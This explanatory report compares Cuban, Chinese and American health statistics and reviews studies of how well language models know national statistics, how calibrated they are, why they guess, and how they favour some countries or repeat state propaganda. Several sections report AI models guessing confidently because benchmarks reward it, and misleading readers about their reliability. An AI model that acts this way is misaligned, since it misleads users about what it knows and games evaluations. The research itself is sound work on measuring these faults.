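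Many Americans with insurance also struggle to pay for care. A 2024 Commonwealth Fund survey found that nearly one in four adults was insured all year but *underinsured*, meaning that their deductibles or other costs were high for their income. *A One-Pager on What's Wrong with U.S. Health Care*, from the health policy research group KFF, puts the number of people with medical debt at about 100 million. An assistant that cited only the 91.7 per cent with insurance would leave out most of what Americans complained about on Xiaohongshu.

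### Cuba's infant deaths

Infant mortality is the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 born alive. People often use it to judge a whole health system, and for years it seemed to show that Cuba's was better than America's. In 2004, Cuba reported a rate of 5.8 and the United States 6.8. Cuba's rate later fell to 4.0, the lowest in Latin America, according to *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries*, a review of heart screening in newborns.

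The dispute concerns babies who die around the time of birth. A baby who is born alive and dies an hour later counts as an infant death, but one who dies in the womb late in pregnancy counts as a late foetal death, or stillbirth, which the infant mortality rate excludes. If a doctor records a baby who lived for an hour as a stillbirth, the rate falls even though no more babies have survived.

Late foetal deaths and deaths in the first week of life share many causes, so the ratio between them usually stays within a certain range. In a 2015 study, the economist Roberto Gonzalez compared this ratio across countries. He found six late foetal deaths for each first-week death in Cuba, compared with between 1.04 and 3.03 elsewhere. *The Myth of Cuban Health* (2021), published by Victims of Communism, a foundation that campaigns against communist governments, cites the result as a sign that Cuban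 doctors reclassified early deaths as stillbirths.

Gonzalez also estimated what Cuba's infant mortality rate would have been in 2004 with a normal ratio of late foetal to first-week deaths. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, the estimate was between 7.45 and 11.46 instead of 5.8. A simple calculation gives almost the same range. If there were 2.3 recorded first-week deaths per 1,000 births and six times as many late foetal deaths, or 13.8, the total was 16.1. With a ratio of 3.03, 4.0 of these would be first-week deaths, which adds 1.7 to the infant mortality rate. With a ratio of 1.04, the number would be 7.9, which adds 5.6. The corrected rate is then between 7.5 and 11.4, and even the lower end is above the American rate.

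Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) suggest a motive in a passage from *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* quoted by the economics site Econlib, where they write that Cuban doctors have targets for health outcomes and face penalties for missing them. They also argue that repression, including pressure on women to end risky pregnancies, accounts for much of the remaining success. The heart-screening review, by contrast, describes abortion as a legal option after a diagnosis. More than 99 per cent of pregnant women in Cuba have a foetal heart scan, and many pregnancies are ended after the scan finds a serious defect. These abortions lower infant mortality without any false records. Whether they are good care depends on whether the women chose freely, which the death rate doesn't measure.

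There are good replies to the stronger accusations. Doctors elsewhere also classify these deaths inconsistently. *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death* (Woods, Davis and colleagues, 2014) found that in North Carolina the classification depended partly on the hospital, even after adjusting for differences between mothers and babies. *3.2 million stillbirths*, a review of the worldwide evidence, lists clinical, cultural and clerical reasons for such errors, so an odd ratio doesn't prove fraud. Countries also define foetal deaths differently. Mexico's official indicators include them at every stage of pregnancy, according to *Recalculation of the late fetal death rate in Mexico, 2013–2023* (Lara Lona, Buekens and colleagues, 2026). And Gonzalez's correction assumes that Cuba's true ratio is within the range found elsewhere, which nobody can check without the original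 records.

Cuba also provides real care to pregnant women. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Prenatal Health in Cuba* says that some American women reach their last three months of pregnancy without seeing a doctor or nurse, and that this is hard to imagine in Cuba because its care network is so closely tied to local communities. For children under 15, Haakenstad and colleagues gave Cuba 82.1 on the quality index in 2019, compared with 86.3 for the United States and 58.7 for Latin America and the Caribbean, though errors in a country's death records can make such scores inaccurate.

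Ordinary inconsistency could explain a somewhat unusual ratio, but a ratio twice as high as anywhere else in the comparison is hard to explain without systematic reclassification. Cuba's official infant mortality rate was therefore probably too low. The evidence suggests that Cuba did very well for a poor country, but it doesn't show that Cuban babies were safer than American ones in 2004. A better comparison would use perinatal mortality, which counts late foetal and first-week deaths together, so moving a death from one category to the other doesn't change the total.

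Even by official figures, Cuba no longer has a lower infant mortality rate than the United States. Cuba's reported rate rose above 7 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2021, during the country's economic crisis, and was 7.1 in 2023, when the American rate was 5.6.

### "Healthcare is better there"

An assistant can't check the claim that healthcare is better in China, or in the United States, until someone says what "better" means. Each of these narrower claims has an answer:

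- **"More people have health insurance in China."** True as a share of the population, by about three percentage points. But China's larger population means that it has more uninsured people, roughly 70 million against 28 million.
- **"Illness can ruin an American family but not a Chinese one."** False. Medical debt is common in the United States, but Chinese insurance leaves patients with over a third of the country's health spending, and most people have the weaker scheme. Which country has more ruined families is a separate question, and these figures don't settle it.
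- **"Americans are less likely to die of something treatable."** True in 2019, after allowing for risks such as smoking. The lead is clearer for older people than for those of working age.
- **"Chinese people live longer."** True in 2021, but by 2024 the official figures were level.
- **"You see a doctor faster in China."** Unproven, and so is the reverse. Getting to a specialist takes fewer steps in China, but that isn't the same as a shorter wait.
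- **"Chinese healthcare has improved faster."** True. China gained 35 points on the quality index between 1990 and 2019 and the United States 8.5, though China started much lower and had more room to improve.

Someone with diabetes who is choosing between jobs in Shanghai and Houston needs to know what insurance each job provides. The Shanghai employer should be paying into the employee scheme, which covers the better-insured 29 per cent of people in China's public health insurance. In Houston, coverage depends on the employer's plan, including its deductible and what it charges for insulin.

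## Do language models know the figures, and do they know when they don't?

The wage and health figures in the last two sections come from official releases and published research. An assistant that doesn't look such figures up must rely on what it learned in pre-training. Models recall much more about some countries than about others, and many give a number even when they have little basis for one.

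### The same questions about three countries

The clearest recent evidence comes from Nigeria. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate two reasons a model might get a Nigerian statistic wrong. The model might handle the language of the question badly, or it might never have learned the fact.

Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, and translated them into English. The team then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, taking the answers from each country's official statistics. Three countries and five languages gave 1,500 questions for each of eight models. Six were large general models from the United States, Europe and China, and two were small ones that developers had adapted to Nigerian languages. This is the average percentage of correct answers:

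| Questions about | Asked in English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, models scored 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points, so most of the failures came from missing knowledge, not the language. In a test of this explanation, asking in a Nigerian language and requesting the answer in English changed average accuracy by less than two points.

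Language mattered more for facts the models did have. On the British and American questions, switching to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points. The drop varied by model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while the Chinese model Qwen3 and the French model Mistral Large 3 lost about two-thirds of their accuracy.

Even the strongest models did much better on some countries than on others. The best three scored between 66 and 79 per cent on the British and American questions, but no model got more than 31 per cent on Nigeria in any language.

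The team then built English question sets for all 54 African countries and gave them to Claude Opus 5. It correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions on politics and 96 per cent of those on culture, but only 26 per cent of those on statistics. An assistant that can name a country's leaders and landmarks may therefore not know its child mortality rate. Anyone who tested it only on the easy facts would trust its figures too much.

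Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the models do badly because of the format of the data, though they didn't test this directly. Official figures are public, but many appear only in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. The age of the data doesn't seem to be the problem, since the models did about equally badly on Nigeria's 2006 census and on a 2024 survey.

The Nigerian result has some limitations. One survey report supplied 81 of the 100 reference answers, so the score partly measures how well models learned that report. Claude Opus 5 also graded the models' answers, including its own, and no human checked its grading. But models show the same weakness in statistics on the 54-country sets, which draw on other sources, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one report.

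A model that gives a wrong answer may still have absorbed some relevant information. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, looked at models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to an answer. A simple formula fitted to these numbers estimated county unemployment and company assets better than the models' written answers did, and a few dozen known values were enough to fit it. Some of what a model knows is evidently lost before it writes its answer, which is all the user sees.

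### How far off are the answers?

*NaijaFacts* marks answers right or wrong, so a near miss counts the same as a wild one. An earlier test measured the size of the errors. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including unemployment, maternal mortality and output per worker, for about 200 countries. They scored each answer as follows:

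Error = |answer − true value| ÷ the larger of the two

An answer of 60 when the true figure is 40 has an error of 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and rose steadily to 0.480 for low-income ones. All 20 models were less accurate about some regions than others.

The best model had an average error of 0.19, and newer models are probably more accurate. But the 2026 results for Nigeria suggest that the gap between countries remains.

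### What about China and the United States?

Neither test compares living conditions in these two countries. *WorldBench* covers nearly every country, but its main results are averages for regions and income groups. Models often did badly on East Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China but also many small island states. *NaijaFacts* includes two Chinese models but no questions about China, so it can't show whether they know Chinese statistics better than American models do. The American models had no clear advantage on questions about their own country. Their scores on American questions were 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher than their scores on British ones.

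*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which tests models on cultural facts, comes closest to a direct comparison. On questions about monuments, all six of the small, older models did better on the United States than on China, by 3 to 28 points, though their scores varied so widely that the smaller gaps mean little. *TiEBe* (2025) tests recall of notable events in China and other countries. Models recall monuments and famous events well even for countries whose statistics they don't know, so neither study is much evidence of whether they know about rents or medical bills.

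No published test appears to ask matched questions about wages, housing costs or healthcare in China and the United States. The gap is probably smaller than for Nigeria, because journalists often write about the Chinese economy. If Afolabi and colleagues are right about tables and prose, models should do fairly well on figures that often appear in the news, such as China's economic growth, and worse on those needed for these comparisons, such as the median rural income or the share of a hospital bill the resident insurance scheme pays.

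### One weak figure spoils the comparison

Unequal knowledge does more damage to a comparison than to a question about one country. Suppose a model's figure for country A is 100, give or take 5, and its figure for country B is 40, give or take 12. The obvious answer is that A's figure is 2.5 times B's. But the ratio could be much lower or higher:

Lowest ratio = 95 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.8

Highest ratio = 105 ÷ 28 ≈ 3.8

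Both extremes require the two errors to fall in opposite directions, so a value nearer the middle is more likely. Still, the model's knowledge is compatible with both "about twice" and "almost four times", which would give readers very different impressions.

Almost all of the spread in the ratio comes from the error in B's figure. Even if A's figure were exact, the ratio could still be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.6. Halving the error in B's figure would narrow that range to between 2.1 and 3.1. An assistant with time to look up only one figure should therefore look up the one with the larger likely error, even if the user lives in the other country.

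The ranking is safer than the ratio, and the assistant can state it with confidence because A is ahead throughout the range. If A's figure were 50 instead of 100, with the same margin of 5, the ranking would be uncertain too, because A might be 45 and B 52. These errors of memory add to the problems in the statistics themselves, such as which workers are counted and which conversion rate is used.

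### Models that make countries too similar

The errors in that example could go either way, but models also make errors that run in one direction. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Four models received a description of each person, including country, income, health, education and opinions, and predicted how satisfied the person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10. The study then compared these predictions with people's own survey answers.

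After allowing for income, health and the other personal characteristics, the real differences in satisfaction relative to the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0, while the models' differences mostly stayed between −0.5 and +0.5. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the models rated them level with Americans or below. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest adjusted scores, but the models rated them only slightly worse than average.

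The models also misjudged what goes with a satisfying life, giving too much weight to education and too little to how free people felt to run their own lives. Their errors were larger for countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which fits the idea that the models learned mostly from text about rich, connected places.

When a user asks whether people are happier in one country or its rival, a model that shrinks differences in this way may answer "about the same" only because it has little information about either country and places both near the middle. The user could mistake that answer for careful impartiality.

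The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and are now old. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, ran a similar experiment in September 2026 with six newer models and almost 94,000 people. Within each income group, the models' predictions varied 24 to 60 per cent less than people's real answers. Any method that makes one best guess per person reduces variation somewhat, and ordinary statistical regressions did so too. The newer models predicted that average satisfaction rises by 0.24 to 0.28 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, close to the 0.22 found in the survey. But the experiment did not repeat the test of average differences between countries, and nobody has shown whether the newest models still understate those.

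### What good calibration means

A model with patchy knowledge would do much less harm if it said which of its figures were shaky. Calibration has a formal definition. An assistant is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p:

Share of correct answers among those given with confidence p = p

A model should be right on 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence. If it gives ranges with 90 per cent confidence, such as "between 28 and 52", nine out of ten of them should contain the true value.

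Researchers often score confidence with the *Brier score*, which meteorologists first used to judge weather forecasts. For N answers it is:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is a perfect score and lower is better. Take three assistants that each give 100 figures and get 70 of them right:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Brier score |
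|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on every figure | 0.30 |
| B | 70% on every figure | 0.21 |
| C | 90% on 60 figures (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0.15 |

The first assistant's 30 wrong answers each add an error of 1², so its average error is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.30. The second is perfectly calibrated but not very helpful, because it attaches the same warning to everything. The third is also perfectly calibrated, and it tells the user which figures to check. Although all three know the same amount, the third is far better for comparing countries, because it will tend to express more doubt about the country it knows less about.

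Assistants rarely give percentages, though. They write "about", "roughly" or "it is well established that", and readers have to guess how much doubt these words express. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that readers of models' standard explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the probability that the model assigned to its answer, readers judged the answers' reliability more accurately. So the models had useful information about their own reliability that their usual wording didn't convey. An assistant may also match the certainty of the user's question, which is a separate fault.

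Citations can mislead in the same way. Moayeri and colleagues checked 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank against the Bank's own data. The average error was 0.465, no lower than in answers without a citation. One figure was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten.

Asking a model the same question several times is a rough check on whether it knows the answer, since its answers should vary more if it is guessing. In *WorldBench* this worked well for population, where the correlation between the spread of a model's answers and its error was 0.75. For output per worker at purchasing power parity, the test's closest statistic to a measure of living standards, the correlation was about zero, so a model that gives the same figure every time may still be wrong.

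### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because developers reward them for it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models by these scores will end up with models that always answer.

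Their remedy is to penalise mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. If the assistant should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, a wrong answer should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points:

Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty for a mistake is three points. A model that is 70 per cent sure would then lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

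The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health and law. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to get a difficult question wrong than right.

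The firm revised the questions in October 2026, and the current results are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. They include a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Guessing rates vary widely, and the two most accurate models both guess often. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, guessed on 4 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second for factual accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first, with 79 per cent of answers correct and a main score of 67. These two numbers imply that it gets about 12 per cent of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the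 21 per cent that it fails to answer correctly.

A model can have a high rate even if only a minority of its answers are wrong. About one in eight of Claude Fable 5.2's answers is wrong. A model that knows little can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 per cent.

Developers can reduce guessing quickly when they try. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent with the release of GPT-6 Astra. That was on the old questions, so the 59 per cent for its successor doesn't show that guessing has risen again. The incentives remain mixed, however, because Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations in its overall ranking of models.

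The questions in this test are difficult and aren't specifically about living conditions, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will invent 59 per cent of the wage figures it doesn't know. But a person comparing two countries is likely to ask for at least one obscure figure, and a model with this tendency will often give one even when it doesn't know the answer.

### What looking things up repairs

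The most direct remedy for missing figures is retrieval, which means that the assistant looks up documents or data while answering instead of relying on memory. Moayeri and colleagues tested a model from the company Cohere with and without an internet search. Searching cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between the income groups with the highest and lowest error fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The result comes from only one model, from 2023, but it makes sense because a search engine can find the fertility rate of Chad about as easily as that of France.

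An error of 0.231 is still large, and search alone can't fix some of the remaining problems, such as figures from the wrong year. When Moayeri and colleagues compared the figures models gave from memory with data from different years, 13 of the 20 models came closest to the 2021 data, which was already out of date. A search can also return old figures, so an assistant could still compare China's life expectancy for 2021 with America's for 2024.

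Definitions cause similar trouble. China's statistics bureau publishes two very different average wages, and a search may return either. Even careful sources can disagree. While building their African question sets, Afolabi and colleagues noticed that the World Bank and national survey reports gave different fertility rates for the same country, so they took each statistic from one source for all 54 countries. An assistant can do the same where a common source exists, though international figures are often published later than national ones.

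A correct fact can also have unexpected effects on the rest of an answer. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, an earlier version of the life-satisfaction study, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) told Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Claude's predictions for four African countries moved towards the survey results but didn't reach them. Its predictions for Latin America and other places also shifted, although the added sentence didn't mention them specifically. So retrieving a good figure for one country doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the other country correctly.

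Political rivals publish a great deal about each other, and search engines don't separate statistics from propaganda. A search in early 2026 for the American "kill line" could have returned a dozen commentaries from the nationalist site Guancha. An assistant would have been wrong to count them as separate confirmations, because they were all promoting the same meme. It would also be a mistake to leave out every partisan page, since some quote sound data. For example, the foundation that campaigns against communist governments cites a real study of Cuban infant deaths.

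The assistant has to trace a claim back to whoever first counted or recorded what it describes. The record level of American homelessness comes from a national count, and the video of the homeless man who had supposedly once earned a fortune in America comes from an old film about London.

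## Do language models favour some countries over others?

Researchers have tested language models for national bias in several ways, and most of the models favoured some countries over others. Unlike a forgotten or invented figure, which may favour either country, a national bias repeatedly pushes answers in the same direction. But very few of the researchers' questions concerned living conditions, and some of their methods can make a slight preference look like a strong one.

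### Why a lean is hard to measure

A lean is a bias only where the evidence doesn't justify it, so a researcher who wants to find the bias has to subtract the justified part:

National bias = measured lean − lean that the evidence justifies

We can use statistics to work out how much a model's answers should favour one country on incomes or murder rates, but nobody can work out this justified lean for "Which country has the better political system?" without taking a side. Most audits don't subtract the justified lean from the lean they measure, so their results don't isolate bias, even when their titles refer to it.

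Models also tend to agree with the statements they are given. If a model agrees that Chinese cities are safer than American ones, its answer may reflect how it rates the two countries, or it may agree with almost any statement. Repeating the question doesn't show which, because the model will probably agree again either way.

### Asking the question both ways

*Dual framing* separates a model's lean towards one country from a habit of agreeing with statements. The model judges the statement "A does better than B" several times, and the researcher scores each answer on a scale, such as +2 for "strongly agree", +1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and −2 for "strongly disagree". The average score is *a*. In separate conversations, the model judges "B does better than A", and the average score is *r*.

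Suppose that each score combines a lean towards A with a habit of agreeing. The lean raises *a* and lowers *r*, while the habit raises both:

a = habit + lean

r = habit − lean

Subtracting the equations removes the habit, and adding them removes the lean:

Lean towards A = (a − r) ÷ 2

Habit of agreeing = (a + r) ÷ 2

Here are two imaginary models that respond identically to "A does better than B":

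| Model | a | r | Lean towards A | Habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Partial | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agreeable model favours neither country, and the partial model favours A, but less strongly than its answer to the original statement suggested. Testing only that statement would make both models appear to favour A strongly.

The formulas assume that the habit is equally strong for both statements. If a model agrees more readily with praise of one country than with praise of the other, the difference will show up as a lean. A negative habit can also result from accurate answers. Official life expectancy in 2024 was the same in both countries, so an accurate model should reject both "people live longer in China" and "people live longer in the United States". Scores of −2 on both would correctly give a lean of zero, but they would also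 give a habit of −2, which could be mistaken for contrariness.

### Chinese and American models

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2025) applied dual framing to disputes between the United States and China. The results here come from the June 2026 revision, which has newer models and rewritten questions. It covers five Chinese models, five American ones and one from the French company Mistral. Each model judged statements on seven topics, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and tariffs. It judged each wording 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 answers across all models.

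Each reversed statement swaps the outcomes and keeps the countries in place. For example, one statement is that US tariffs on Chinese goods "do more to safeguard economic security than to disrupt global trade", and its reverse is that they do more to disrupt global trade than to safeguard economic security. The team scored each answer from −2 for the Chinese side to +2 for the American side. If *a* is the level of agreement with a statement that favours the American side and *r* is the level of agreement with its reverse, the two answers score *a* and −*r*, and their average is (*a* − *r*) ÷ 2.

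Mistral's model agreed with the statements more than any other model did, averaging +1.22, but its lean was only +0.05. These figures imply average scores of about 1.27 for statements on the American side and 1.17 for those on the Chinese side. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was just as sensitive to the wording as Mistral, but its lean was −0.73. A test that only counted agreement would not have shown this difference in lean.

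All five Chinese models leaned towards China, by an average of 0.75. The American models fell on both sides of zero and averaged +0.12. Every model moved towards the Chinese side in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. The gap between Chinese and American models was 1.50 points on Taiwan and 1.18 on Xinjiang, but only 0.38 on tariffs and 0.14 on alternatives to the dollar.

The scores show which government would like an answer, not whether the answer is right. On the tariff question, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 scored −1.25, further towards the Chinese side than any Chinese model, but an American economist who favours free trade might give the same answer. Guey and colleagues also tried their method on scientific questions, such as whether human activity or natural variability has driven more of the recent warming. Models with a firm view reached the maximum lean of +2, which in this case is the correct answer.

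The results of the original 2025 version were more symmetrical, with American models mostly favouring the United States and Chinese models favouring China. Some of its paired statements were not true opposites. For example, it paired the claim that the United States was justified in opposing a rival to the dollar with the claim that alternatives to the dollar benefit the world economy. A model can reject both without contradicting itself. Because the team changed both the models and the questions between versions, comparing the results can't show whether American models have become less favourable to their own country.

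### When models can write freely

Guey and colleagues offered four possible answers with no middle option, but people rarely talk to an assistant that way. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) instead set ordinary writing tasks, such as a letter to the user's boss or an outline for a report. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined these issues with 100 task templates, three ways of presenting each issue and two languages, and gave the resulting 36,000 prompts to each of four models. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the stance of each text.

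The table shows the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones. A positive number means the model supported the things it wrote about more often than it criticised them.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
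| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

All four models, including the two Chinese ones, were mostly critical on the China issues in English. That alone doesn't show a bias against China, because the topics drawn from American news included cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, which few writers would praise. Comparing each model's answers in English and Chinese is fairer, since the issues stay the same. Every model was more favourable on the China issues in Chinese than in English, by between 17 and 43 points.

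After the switch to Chinese, the Chinese models became more critical on the US issues, while the American models became slightly more supportive. But support for an issue isn't always support for the country. The US list includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that welcomes this counts as supportive.

When models were allowed to be neutral, between 43 and 67 per cent of the texts in each group took no side. Tests that force a choice hide this neutrality, so they can show which side a model tends to favour but not how often a user would notice the preference.

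National loyalty is also a poor description of DeepSeek. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models in March 2025 to rate leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok or Mistral did, but it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. Among the places listed, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest and, like the other three models, China and Russia lowest. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

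DeepSeek rates China more favourably than other models do, but still ranks it low among countries. An audit that reported only one of these comparisons would be misleading. When the researchers asked in Chinese, ratings of Xi and China rose.

### The same policy with a different backer

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) avoided the problem of real differences between countries by changing only the country's name. Four models gave scores from 0 to 100 to two fairly dull international policies, a shared platform for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyberattacks. A final sentence said that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. Each model gave ten scores for every combination, first as a bare number and then, in a separate run, with a short reason.

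This is how many points the policies lost, on average, when the backer was China or Russia instead of the United States:

| Model | China, number only | China, with a reason | Russia, number only | Russia, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 27.0 |

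Policies with European backing scored about the same as those with American backing. DeepSeek's scores barely varied by backer when it wasn't asked for a reason, but when it was, its average for policies with Chinese support fell from 84.8 to 61.5. Its reasons mentioned data sharing and trust. Asking for a reason had the opposite effect on Gemini, whose penalty for Chinese support fell by more than half. Asking for an explanation can therefore change a model's judgement, so an audit that uses only one format may miss or exaggerate a bias.

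Some of these penalties are defensible. A government might hesitate to report cyberattacks through a system that Russia supports, and Claude's penalties came mostly from the security policy. For the customs platform, Claude took off 8 points for Chinese support and 1 for Russian support. Gemini took off 27.5 points for Chinese support and 48.5 for Russian support, and it is hard to see why Russian support should make export forms that much worse. The exact sizes of the penalties may not hold for other subjects, because the experiment covers only two policies and ten runs of one model are not equivalent to the opinions of ten people.

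A similar reaction to official statistics would affect comparisons of living conditions, because most figures on Chinese wages and healthcare come from the Chinese government. Chupilkin did not test this.

### Rich places and poor places

Language models also have biases that follow wealth more than alliances. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025, each asking it to choose between two places. They used 311 kinds of comparison between countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods. Some had a measurable answer, such as which country has the fastest-growing technology sector, while others were subjective, such as where people are more beautiful. The model had to reply with only the name of a place.

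ChatGPT tended to choose richer regions, including the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia, as "better", "smarter" or "happier", according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*. It usually put much of Africa and the Middle East at the bottom, along with some Asian and Latin American countries. The pattern was the same for questions of taste and for more factual ones. When ChatGPT was asked where people are "smarter", almost every low-income country ranked at the bottom.

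The study's size makes its rankings stable, but it can't remove the effect of the forced choice. If a model is very slightly more likely to name the richer of two countries, it may name that country nearly every time when it can't decline and its settings favour the most likely answer. The rankings can therefore make a faint association look strong. In an ordinary conversation, the same model might refuse to say where people are smarter. Kerche and colleagues accept that their format suppresses nuance but consider it useful for exposing bias.

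Whether the choices are biased depends on the question. Rich countries have higher incomes and usually better hospitals, so choosing them on those questions may be correct. Choosing them as "smarter" has no such justification. Richer countries tend to report higher life satisfaction, which partly supports choosing them as "happier", but there are many exceptions, including some in Latin America. A tendency to favour rich countries would probably also count against Cuba in a comparison with the United States, even on questions where Cuba does well for its income.

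The researchers chose GPT-4o mini because it was 20 times cheaper than GPT-4o and differed from it in less than 3 per cent of cases in pilot tests. Both models are now old, and the study can't show whether current ones make the same choices.

### False stories from rival governments

A model that favours a country might also be more likely to agree with falsehoods that flatter it. To test this, Chang and colleagues told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to view a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The models agreed more with flattering falsehoods when told to view the leader more favourably. The pattern was weaker and less regular for hostile falsehoods, especially in GPT-4o.

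The researchers assigned the attitudes, so the experiment shows how well a model plays an assigned role. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's own relatively mild view of Xi leads it to accept false stories about him as true.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and another worded as if it had. Six popular chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions in July 2026.

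On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

Under NPR's fairly strict standard, an answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a false story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such questions are rare in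 normal use.

In NPR's comparison, the chatbots also did better than a search engine's first page of links, failing less often to challenge a story at all. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. These results are reassuring, but all the questions were in English.

The results were worse in Mandarin. In a separate NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24 per cent of their answers to ordinary questions in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. DeepSeek's figure rose from 30 to 50 per cent, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did somewhat better in Mandarin. Because the audit used only ten claims, one unusual claim can shift a chatbot's score considerably.

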